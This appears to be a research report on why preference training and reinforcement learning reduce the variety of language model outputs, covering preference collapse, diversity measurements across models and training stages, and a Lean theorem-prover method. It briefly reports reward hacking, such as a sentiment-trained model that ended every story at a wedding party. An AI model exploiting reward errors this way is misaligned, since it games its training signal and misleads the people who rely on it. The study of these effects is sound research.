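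Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference model for the KL penalty, so the penalty does not restore variety lost during fine-tuning.

### From comparisons to a graded score

Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. To get a score from these choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring y to y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

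P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) / ( exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)) )

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it to minimize −ln P(winner beats loser) over all the comparisons. If 99% of annotators prefer one answer to another, the fitted gap between their scores is ln(99/1), or 4.6. If 60% do, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41.

DPO reads the reward off the language model itself. Solving the tilting formula for r gives

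r(y) = β ln( q(y) / p(y) )

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the same loss and trains q directly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this implicit reward is undefined for answers the reference model never gives and unreliable for those it rarely gives.

Annotators have to pick a winner even when both answers are fine, so both methods produce a graded score. Suppose 99% of them prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one, and 60% prefer a formal harmless answer to a chatty one. With β = 1, tilting multiplies the odds of harmless over harmful by 99 and the odds of formal over chatty by 1.5. With β = 0.25, the factors are about 96 million and 5.1. A developer who lowers β to suppress harmful answers therefore also makes chatty answers rarer relative to formal ones.

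A reward model also scores each answer in isolation. If one joke scores slightly above all others, it keeps that advantage however often it has been told, and only the KL penalty discourages the language model from telling it to every user.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty itself can erase minority preferences. One of their examples is the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the possible answers. Combining the Bradley–Terry model with the tilting formula gives

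odds of coffee after training = odds under the reference model × (odds among annotators)^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea. The table gives the share of answers that suggest coffee.

| Reference model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 | With the matching regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% | 60% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% | 60% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.98% | 60% |
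| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% | 60% |

With β = 1, the trained model matches the annotators only if the reference model was evenly split. If the reference model suggests coffee 99% of the time, the trained model suggests tea less than 1% of the time, although 40% of annotators prefer it. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives an answer so little probability that no realistic reward can bring it back. Separately, a small β makes the trained model almost always give the answer that 60% of annotators prefer, even when the reference model is evenly split.

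Xiao and colleagues show that the bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and even when another divergence of the same family replaces KL. Stopping training early reduces the bias but leaves the training target unchanged. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* uses "preference collapse" for the simpler collapse that occurs when training has no KL penalty.

To find a better penalty, Xiao and colleagues looked for a function R such that maximizing

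Σ q(y) ( r(y) + R(q(y)) )

makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the annotators' own split under the Bradley–Terry model. Setting the derivatives to zero leads to a differential equation, q R″ + 2R′ + 1/q = 0, whose solutions are

R(q) = −ln q + C₁ + C₂/q

The constants don't affect the optimum, because C₁ adds the same amount to every answer's reward and C₂/q adds a fixed total when averaged over q. The remaining term, −ln q, averages to the entropy, so the matching regularizer is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1.

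*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. A KL penalty rewards both entropy and likelihood under the reference model, and the paper proposes weighting the two separately. With weight a on entropy and b on likelihood, the optimum is proportional to p(y)^(b/a) exp(r(y)/a), where p is the reference model and r is the reward. The usual KL penalty sets a = b = β, and the matching regularizer sets a = 1 and b = 0.

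Setting b to zero removes the term that keeps the text fluent. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, the reward model was not trained on most of them, and the entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over them. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, with the pure entropy bonus, the perplexity of its answers was 2,344, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 with the entropy bonus and 5.48 with the KL penalty. Their working version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and uses the KL penalty for the rest.

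They tested this version by drawing pairs of answers and comparing the trained model's relative odds of giving each answer with the reward model's preference between them. The average KL divergence between the odds and the preferences fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 under this version for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

We can learn less about opinions from that test than the coffee example suggests. The odds between two sampled answers are usually extreme even before preference training, and Xiao and colleagues suspect the reason is length, since an answer's probability shrinks exponentially as it gets longer. A model can recommend tea 40% of the time even if it does so in thousands of different wordings, each very improbable.

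The matching regularizer doesn't preserve benign variety in this report's sense either, since it replaces the reference model's frequencies with the annotators' votes. In the last row of the table, coffee rises from 10% to 60%. That is an improvement if the developer trusts the annotators more than the training text to show how common each answer should be.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Later papers most often cite the experiment by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, to summarize Reddit posts, using about 120,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

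Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Per-input variety is how much the 16 summaries of one post differ from each other, averaged over posts. Across-input variety is how much summaries of different posts differ from each other, using one summary per post. A model with low across-input variety writes in much the same way whatever the prompt.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety in three ways. They counted distinct short word sequences, compared sentence embeddings (vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings), and checked whether texts contradict or imply each other. On the first two metrics, RLHF had much lower variety than supervised fine-tuning among outputs for the same input, and lower variety by a much smaller margin across inputs. On the third metric, there was no meaningful difference within or across inputs, so the summaries had become more alike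 in wording and topic but not more consistent in what they claimed. Kirk and colleagues saw the same trends in OPT models of five sizes.

They also tried best-of-16 with the same reward model. Its across-input variety was similar to or higher than that of the fine-tuned model on the first two metrics, so selecting by reward does not by itself make a model's answers to different prompts alike. GPT-4 judged its summaries the best, followed by those from RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning, but best-of-16 requires generating 16 samples for each answer.

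However, in a second task, following general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that their metrics, which suit short texts, had missed a difference because these answers were long and RLHF made them longer.

They also raised the weight of the KL penalty, expecting to recover some variety. The summaries got worse, and per-input variety fell further. The tilting formula predicts more variety, since a larger β should keep the model closer to the more varied fine-tuned one. Real training evidently does not reach the optimum the formula describes.

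### Eighteen models in 2026

Embedding comparisons also underlie a broader claim, that models now give nearly the same answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025) named this the Artificial Hivemind, meaning both that a single model repeats itself and that different models resemble each other. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the evidence and found much of it weak. Jiang and colleagues had reported that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters, but several reanalyses contradicted this. Jiang and colleagues had also compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same question will look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence fails to establish the Hivemind, but they do not rule it out.

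The most detailed measurements so far come from Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They asked 18 models open-ended questions and kept 279 for which every model had at least 30 usable answers. They scored the answers on 25 metrics, from overall meaning to the use of headings.

For each metric, they computed an index of how similar different models are. The index is 1 if answers from two models differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and 0 if they differ as much as answers picked at random from all questions and models. They also compared 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026.

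| Metric | Similarity between models | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 | −10% |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 | +10% |
| Use of lists | 0.70 | −40% |
| Length | 0.43 | +32% |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.34 | +1% |
| Richness of vocabulary | 0.33 | +78% |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 | +85% |
| Closing phrases | 0.10 | +169% |

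Answers from different models now share themes and tend to use lists, but they differ more than before in length, vocabulary, and how they begin and end. Embeddings show the answers becoming more similar in meaning, while sentence-by-sentence matching shows their specific content becoming less similar.

Answers from the same model mostly became less varied. The distance between them changed significantly on 22 of the 25 metrics. It shrank on 17 of those, which covered meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style, and grew on the other five. Answers from different models became less alike.

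The yearly comparison cannot show that preference training is responsible, because size, architecture and training data all changed between releases. Qiu and colleagues therefore also compared successive training stages of two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Preference training brought the two models' answers closer in content, with the embedding distance between them falling from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Stylistic differences in headings and in opening and closing phrases emerged during supervised fine-tuning and had widened further by the end of training.

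Qiu and colleagues also had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity correlated only moderately with the ratings for meaning (0.42, compared with 0.61 for sentence matching) and not significantly with the ratings for form. Much of the earlier evidence, including Kirk and colleagues', relies partly on embeddings, which can miss differences in specific content and presentation that readers notice.

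Variety can also shift from between answers to within each one, where these comparisons would not measure it. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes a model that gives different answers when asked repeatedly from one that puts several viewpoints into each answer. Current models tend toward the second. A single answer to a contested question may therefore cover more viewpoints than before, even though asking again produces a similar answer.

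### The random number that was always 97

Much of RLHF's reputation for destroying variety comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture about OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model concentrated its probability on 97. The post's original title blamed RLHF, but the author later learned that OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples.

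A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested the prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and did not find the collapse to 97. Across four prompts, two of them new, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models.

The follow-up tested few prompts and measured the spread of only the next token. One commenter objected that a model can vary its words and still end every story at a wedding party, as an OpenAI model did after too much training on a reward for positive sentiment. The commenter also found text-davinci-003 much more monotonous than text-davinci-002 at poetry, though that is one user's impression. Conjecture also noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, released after the post was written, did show lower entropy after RLHF.

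The episode shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning. Human preferences could still be the cause, because fine-tuning only on top-rated samples also lets raters decide which answers the model learns from.

### Where OLMo 3 lost its variety

More recent work traces much of the loss of variety to stages before preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which has public checkpoints from every training stage. For 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers per prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

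Two lines of the model, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The table gives the variety lost at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, along with accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

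| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% | 93% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% | 80% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% | 50–61% |

DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that Think still had and more than a third of what Instruct still had. Imitation had already narrowed Think more, so Instruct had more variety left to lose. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO raised variety slightly.

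On story prompts, Think's wording became more varied while its stories became more alike. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This fits what Qiu and colleagues found when they compared models.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained on six tasks with checkable answers when they counted only correct answers. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the loss remained, and in mathematics 57% to 64% did. On two programming tests, 38% and under 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there was wrong code.

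Even so, the narrowing among correct answers has a practical drawback. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve, but among mathematics models with equal accuracy, those with more varied correct answers also gained more from voting.

Supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and dataset, a model can be either less varied or more varied than the text it should match, and that fine-tuning can bring it closer to that text in both cases. Training on a narrow set of examples should still be expected to produce a narrow model, and even millions of examples are a narrow set if only two teachers wrote them.

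### Separating the causes

Preference training could reduce variety because the reward is graded rather than pass/fail, because the optimizer drops answers that the reward would keep, because the data is narrow, or because the model exploits errors in the reward. Most experiments change several of these factors at once.

The clearest test of the graded reward varies its strength and keeps the data fixed. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) did this with preferences from populations split 75 to 25 or 55 to 45 over one trait of an answer at a time. Steerability, the ability of a prompt to move the model toward either side of the split, fell faster under stronger reward pressure, both for RLHF and for DPO on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Losing steerability is a more serious harm than a lopsided default, which matters less if users can ask for the other style.

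A theoretical result supports the same explanation. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyzed DPO when every correct answer is preferred to every wrong one but correct answers aren't ranked against each other. DPO pushes an answer up less strongly as the answer becomes likelier, so rarer correct answers catch up with common ones until they are equally likely. This flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it, whereas filtering would leave the odds between correct answers unchanged. In their analysis, DPO narrows the range of acceptable answers only if the comparisons rank those answers against each other.

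But the optimizer can cause collapse on its own. It did so in Khalifa and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, where two sentences came to dominate the samples despite a yes/no reward and a KL penalty.

One common explanation for the loss of variety is that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is mode-seeking, meaning that dropping an answer adds little to the loss. Suppose a target distribution p gives an answer 5% probability, and the trained model q cuts it to one in a million and scales up the rest. KL(q‖p), the direction this training uses, is then only 0.051 nats, while KL(p‖q) is 0.49, nearly ten times as much. With perfect training the direction would not matter, because both divergences are zero only when the model equals the target. But a real network stops short of the target, and mode-seeking training tends to leave some answers missing.

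*ECHO* (2026) identifies a more specific fault in direct methods such as DPO. The loss compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, so a change that affects both equally barely changes the loss. During training, a shift can build up in the model's final hidden state that is the same at every position and in both kinds of answer. Once the shift raises one token's score above those of the tokens the base model would have chosen, the model's output collapses to a tiny vocabulary.

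Ranking accuracy on new comparisons stayed high throughout, and across training runs it was even negatively correlated (−0.78) with an outside judge's verdict on the text. Hiding the shift from the loss and penalizing it prevented the collapse at up to three times the base training budget. This fix left the preference data unchanged, which isolates the optimizer as the cause of this kind of collapse. The evidence covers 17 families of base models but only two datasets.

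The evidence on training data is less direct. Karouzos and colleagues compared models that OLMo's developers had already trained, and Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model, so the two model lines differ in more than their data. They write that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with data composition and leave direct experiments for later. A clean test would be to fine-tune copies of one base model on examples from two, five and twenty teachers, then apply the same DPO run to each.

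Reward hacking is the least tested of the four. The wedding-party model is an example, since the sentiment reward evidently scored weddings above all other happy events, but it is only an anecdote about extreme training. Kirk and colleagues' best-of-16 result is weak evidence that errors in the reward model were not the main problem in their setting. Best-of-16 would also have favored answers that benefited from those errors, but it can make an answer at most 16 times more likely, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. Isolating the effect would take two runs that differ only in whether the model trains on the true reward or a learned imitation of it.

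### The price of keeping variety

Changes meant to keep more variety have caused other problems. Kirk and colleagues tried a heavier KL penalty, which lowered quality without increasing variety. Xiao and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which ruined a small model's fluency until they restricted the bonus to likely answers.

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems, not much better than the base model's 56%. Stories showed the same tradeoff between variety and quality. The base model's 16 stories were as varied as 6.9 entirely different ones, while Think's and Instruct's were as varied as about 2.6. But a language model acting as judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety and won only about half of its comparisons. Think and Instruct are therefore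 better for a reader who wants one good story, but may not be for a magazine editor who wants ten.

Some newer methods change the preference signal instead of the penalty. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes two of them. DivPO considers diversity when choosing preferred answers, and tie-aware versions of DPO treat answers that annotators rate as nearly equal as ties instead of forcing an arbitrary winner. Ties directly address the loss of variety, because two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds under tilting. They work only as far as annotators or the reward model can recognize a tie, and a 55:45 split of opinion is hard to distinguish from one.

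Prompting takes fewer resources than the other options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably raises the measured variety of answers. Karouzos and colleagues argue instead that only changes in training can help. The change they tried at the time of answering was to suppress the model's written reasoning, which lowered accuracy and recovered almost no variety. They did not test asking the model for something different.

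*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) changes the goal of reinforcement learning instead. Training that maximizes only the expected reward often makes a model favor a few high-scoring answers over equally valid ones, so the paper's method is designed to produce answers that are good, varied and not redundant.

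## Training a theorem prover toward a filtered distribution

Experiments on preference training rarely show why variety disappears, because the reward is graded, learned from people and sometimes wrong. Formal mathematics avoids these complications. In the proof assistant Lean, people write theorems and proofs as code, and a program checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. The bad outputs are then exactly the proofs that Lean rejects. Lean may reject a proof with a good idea because of one misspelled lemma name, but it applies the same rule to every proof.

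Variety also helps here because a model may be able to prove a hard theorem only by an approach it rarely uses, and a user can run it hundreds of times and keep any proof that passes. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore trained a prover toward the filtered distribution.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

For a given theorem, let p be the reference model, w the share of its proofs that are correct, and p* the filtered distribution, which equals p/w for correct proofs and zero for the rest. Reinforcement learning with a yes/no reward and a KL penalty weighted by β has almost the same target distribution when β is small. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to this training minimizing KL divergence in the mode-seeking direction, described in the previous section.

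This direction, KL(q‖target), is reverse KL. It averages over the trained model's own answers, so a correct proof the model never generates adds nothing to the sum. Forward KL, KL(target‖q), averages over the target's answers, so a missing correct proof adds a large penalty. Ordinary training on text minimizes forward KL. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, as a side effect, a model that must cover all its training examples also gives probability to text that was not among them.

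Suppose the reference model proves a theorem by induction 30% of the time and by algebra 30% of the time, and fails otherwise. The filtered distribution is half induction and half algebra. The network can't match it exactly, and training could produce either of two models.

| | Spread-out model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof by induction | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Proof by algebra | 0.45 | 0.01 |
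| Failed proof | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL from the filtered distribution | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| Reverse KL to the tilted target, β = 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Reverse KL to the tilted target, β = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Reverse KL to the tilted target, β = 0.05 | 1.72 | 0.78 |

Forward KL is much lower for the spread-out model. Reverse KL is also lower for that model at β = 0.25, but it is lower for the concentrated model at β = 0.1 and below. Dropping one of two equally likely kinds of proof adds at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) to reverse KL, while the penalty for failed proofs grows in proportion to 1/β.

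The table measures reverse KL to the tilted distribution because reverse KL to the filtered one is infinite for any model with some chance of a failed proof, which includes every ordinary language model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this remains true however small β gets, even though the tilted target itself converges to the filtered distribution. Dymetman, a co-author of the Lean study, also gives the general rule for comparing two models q and q′ that pass with probabilities w(q) and w(q′):

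KL(q‖tilted) − KL(q′‖tilted) = KL(q‖p) − KL(q′‖p) − ( w(q) − w(q′) ) / β

As β shrinks, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs any difference in distance from the reference model. A network can reach the highest pass rates most easily by concentrating on a single correct proof, which it can memorize token by token. But to match the filtered distribution, it must learn the right probabilities at every point where correct proofs diverge.

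Dymetman tested this on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The trained model predicted each token from only the one before it, so it could not represent the filtered distribution. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. The same small model trained on forward KL ended 1.0 nats from the filtered distribution, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed model, but only 39% of its sequences passed, compared with 35% for the reference model.

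A larger model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly also collapsed at small β, so limited capacity is not the only cause. Early in training, the pull toward a higher pass rate led this model to a single sequence. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

Dymetman recommends choosing a target pass rate instead of β, because the same β has very different effects on easy and hard problems. A 90% target requires a β of about 0.45 if the reference model passes half the time and 0.23 if it passes 10% of the time.

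### α-divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of measures that runs continuously from forward to reverse KL:

D(q‖p*) = ( 1 − Σ q(y)^α p*(y)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )

This becomes forward KL as α approaches 0 and reverse KL as α approaches 1. At α = 0.5, the divergence is 0.21 for the spread-out model in the table and 0.92 for the concentrated one. At α = 0.9, the values are 1.01 and 0.77, so the concentrated model now has the lower divergence.

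Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into two parts:

D(q‖p*) = ( 1 − w(q)^α ) / ( α(1 − α) ) + w(q)^α D(q₊‖p*)

Here q₊ is the distribution of the trained model's passing proofs alone. The first part depends only on the pass rate, and the second measures how far the mix of passing proofs differs from the reference model's. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit and the mix no longer matters. As α approaches 0, the formula becomes the identity behind GUARD, which gives equal weight to the logarithm of the pass rate and the remaining distortion.

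### The training rule

The method, α-DPG, is a policy gradient algorithm. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training raises the probability of answers that score above average. For each theorem it works as follows:

1. The model writes four proofs and Lean checks them.
2. The algorithm estimates w, the reference model's pass rate. Each passing proof contributes the ratio of its probability under the reference model to its probability under the current model, each failed proof contributes zero, and the estimate is the average. It may not fall below 0.0001.
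3. Each proof gets the pseudo-reward min( (p*(y)/q(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10 ).
4. The algorithm subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other proofs and updates the model.

The pseudo-reward changes as the model changes. At α = 0.25, a correct proof gets 7 if the model now produces it 16 times less often than the target distribution does, 0 if the frequencies match, and −0.875 if the model produces it 16 times too often, which is almost as low as the −1 for a failed proof. At α = 0.999, correct proofs in all three cases score within 0.003 of zero and failed proofs still get −1, so the pseudo-reward is effectively an ordinary yes/no reward.

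The cap of 10 limits the influence of rare proofs. At α = 0.25 it takes effect once a correct proof is about 24 times rarer than it should be. Without the cap, training was unstable at values of α up to about 0.5. The crude estimate of w did less harm, since drawing 128 samples per theorem from the reference model in advance gave no clear improvement over four.

The algorithm builds on distributional policy gradients, which Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019. Khalifa and colleagues adapted the method to control GPT-2. They minimized forward KL with samples from a second copy of the model, and replaced that copy only when the model in training had moved closer to the target. In 2023 Go and colleagues introduced f-DPG, which extends the approach to all f-divergences, a class that includes both directions of KL. Kruszewski and colleagues applied f-DPG to a verifier's verdicts and dropped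 the second copy to save memory, so they needed the cap.

Fine-tuning on the reference model's own passing proofs also targets forward KL, and Kim and colleagues tried this approach for GUARD. But the fixed pool of samples contains few proofs of hard theorems, and the model can overfit to it. α-DPG samples from the model as it improves, so more of the attempts pass.

### Results on 200 theorems

The reference model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, fine-tuned on Lean code but not yet trained by reinforcement learning. Kruszewski and colleagues took about 10,000 solvable problems and held back 200 for testing. They mainly compared their method with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each answer against the average for its group. DeepSeek used GRPO for its R1 reasoning model.

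They measured success in k tries, or pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled proofs is correct. If n samples include c correct ones, the unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 depends mostly on hard theorems: a model that proves a theorem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of success in 16 tries and a 92% chance in 256. With 256 samples per theorem, each of the 200 theorems counts for half a percentage point of pass@256.

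The table also gives the entropy of the lemmas the model chose in its proofs, averaged over theorems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lemma entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| Training directly on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
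| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO raised accuracy on a single try by almost 15 points, but the untrained model was ahead by the time each had 16 tries. With 256 tries, the GRPO-trained model solved 162 theorems and the untrained model solved 173. GRPO also reduced the variety of lemmas the model chose, from the equivalent of about 63 equally common lemmas to about 13.

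Low values of α gave the broadest coverage, and values near 1 matched or slightly beat GRPO on single tries. The lead in coverage was small, however. At α = 0.25, the model solved four more theorems than the untrained model, three more than GRPO with a KL penalty and two more than training directly on pass@k. Results also varied by chance between neighboring settings. At α = 0.96, the model reached 69.6% accuracy on single tries and 86.0% coverage, apparently matching GRPO's accuracy with almost no loss of coverage, but at α = 0.97 coverage was only 81.5%.

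Kruszewski and colleagues also tracked individual theorems. Training with GRPO or with α = 0.999 made many theorems of medium difficulty easy (solved in at least 80% of attempts), but left others with no correct proof in 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, or with GRPO plus the KL penalty, fewer theorems became easy, and only three became unsolvable in 256 attempts. The researchers compared 16 proofs from each model for only one theorem, and GRPO wrote the same proof all 16 times.

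The results support the filtered target more clearly than they support the explanation based on reverse KL. The GRPO run that collapsed had no KL penalty, so its objective gave the same score to the filtered distribution and a single repeated proof. Restoring the penalty recovered all the lost coverage, whereas a heavier penalty in Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiment reduced variety further. The run with the penalty also fell far short of its formal target. With β = 0.1, the tilted distribution for a theorem that the reference model proves 10% of the time would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, but the trained model averaged 60.7%.

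Reverse KL could reduce variety because of the path training takes, or because the optimum a limited network can reach has less variety. Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually during a run to tell these causes apart. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α from the start, the training path would be part of the cause.

### Rewarding variety only among correct answers

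Several research groups have since added a term that rewards variety only among correct answers. The usual bonus for entropy over all outputs also rewards varied mistakes. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, found that such a bonus helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, and hurt on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while an entropy penalty did the opposite. Their method raises the reward of correct answers that were unlikely under the reference model, but not of wrong ones.

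If the extra reward is −γ ln p(y), the odds between two correct answers at the penalized optimum are their reference odds raised to the power 1 − γ/β. When γ is half of β, odds of 8:1 become about 2.8:1, and when γ equals β, they become even. The method flattens the reference distribution instead of preserving it.

Gai and colleagues attribute collapse to two biases: training is more likely to sample, and so reinforce, correct answers that were already common, and each correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it already had. Only the sampling bias reduces variety, because a proportional gain leaves the odds between correct answers unchanged, as filtering does. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also traces the imbalance to training, since the penalized optimum gives no reason to distort those odds. In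 its tests on small Qwen2.5 models, GRPO reduced variety among correct answers on all six mathematics benchmarks.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains how sampling causes collapse when there is no KL penalty. Correct answers that the model writes more often appear more often in training batches and so receive more updates, which makes them more common still. With four samples per problem, an answer with probability 1% appears in about 4% of batches. Between appearances it mostly loses probability to other answers, and eventually it no longer appears in training.

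Adding a penalty that pushes the model toward equal probability for every correct answer raised success within 64 tries by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO for three models, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Single-try accuracy ranged from 2.0 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The largest gain on any one benchmark was 13.3 points on a competition set, or four problems out of 30.

Making all correct answers equally probable is a different goal from filtering. A correct solution can be padded endlessly and stay correct, and long texts are individually improbable, so a rule that favors improbable correct answers probably favors long ones too. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) partly avoids this by comparing solution strategies instead of exact wording, and gives more weight to correct answers whose strategy is rare in the batch.

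Two other methods keep the existing proportions among correct answers. According to Lochab and colleagues, *LAD* (2026) preserves the odds that the previous version of the model gave to correct answers. Since each version serves as the baseline for the next, small errors could accumulate. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a KL penalty only to the distribution among correct answers, which is close to training on the filtered distribution directly. In a controlled test with a known set of correct answers, this penalty kept more of them than an entropy bonus or an ordinary forward or reverse KL penalty did at similar accuracy.

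The reference can also be a set of human demonstrations. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the model's pass rate by a measure of how closely its correct answers resemble those demonstrations, and gives wrong answers no reward. This suits cases where the reference model's usual way of answering is poor, but the result is no longer the filtered distribution.

### Recovering variety without the original training rule

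*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that most of the gain from reinforcement learning does not depend on losing variety. Its hybrid system generates mostly with the base model and substitutes a few of the trained model's token choices. In one comparison, the hybrid solved 27.2% of problems on a single try, close to the trained model's 28.3%. With 256 tries it solved 72.5%, compared with 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the base model. The trained model's results match the pattern seen in Lean, where reinforcement learning improved single attempts but lost some of the base model's ability to solve problems over many attempts.

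Optimizing pass@k directly does not require variety, as GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. If one answer is certainly correct, giving it every time is already optimal. They instead draw a reward function at random from several plausible ones, sample n answers and count only the best under that function.

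The method suits requests on which people disagree. In the earlier drink example, 60% of users want coffee and 40% want tea. If the model gives two answers and suggests coffee with probability q each time, the chance that at least one answer suits a random user is 0.6(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.4(1 − q²), which is highest at q = 0.6, the users' own split. With five answers, the best q falls to about 0.53. A model trained on the average reward would suggest coffee every time.

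### When the filter is a safety rule

The Lean study tests one 7-billion-parameter model on one task, and Kruszewski and colleagues leave code generation and larger models to later work. Pass@256 and lemma entropy measure only breadth, so a model could maintain its scores on both while changing the relative probabilities of correct proofs, which the filtered target was meant to preserve.

The model followed the filter less closely at α = 0.25, where 38% of single attempts failed, than at α = 0.999, where 28% failed. In Lean, a failed proof only wastes computing time, because the checker runs on every attempt. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to the filter would be more worrying in a model trained to follow a policy on its behavior.

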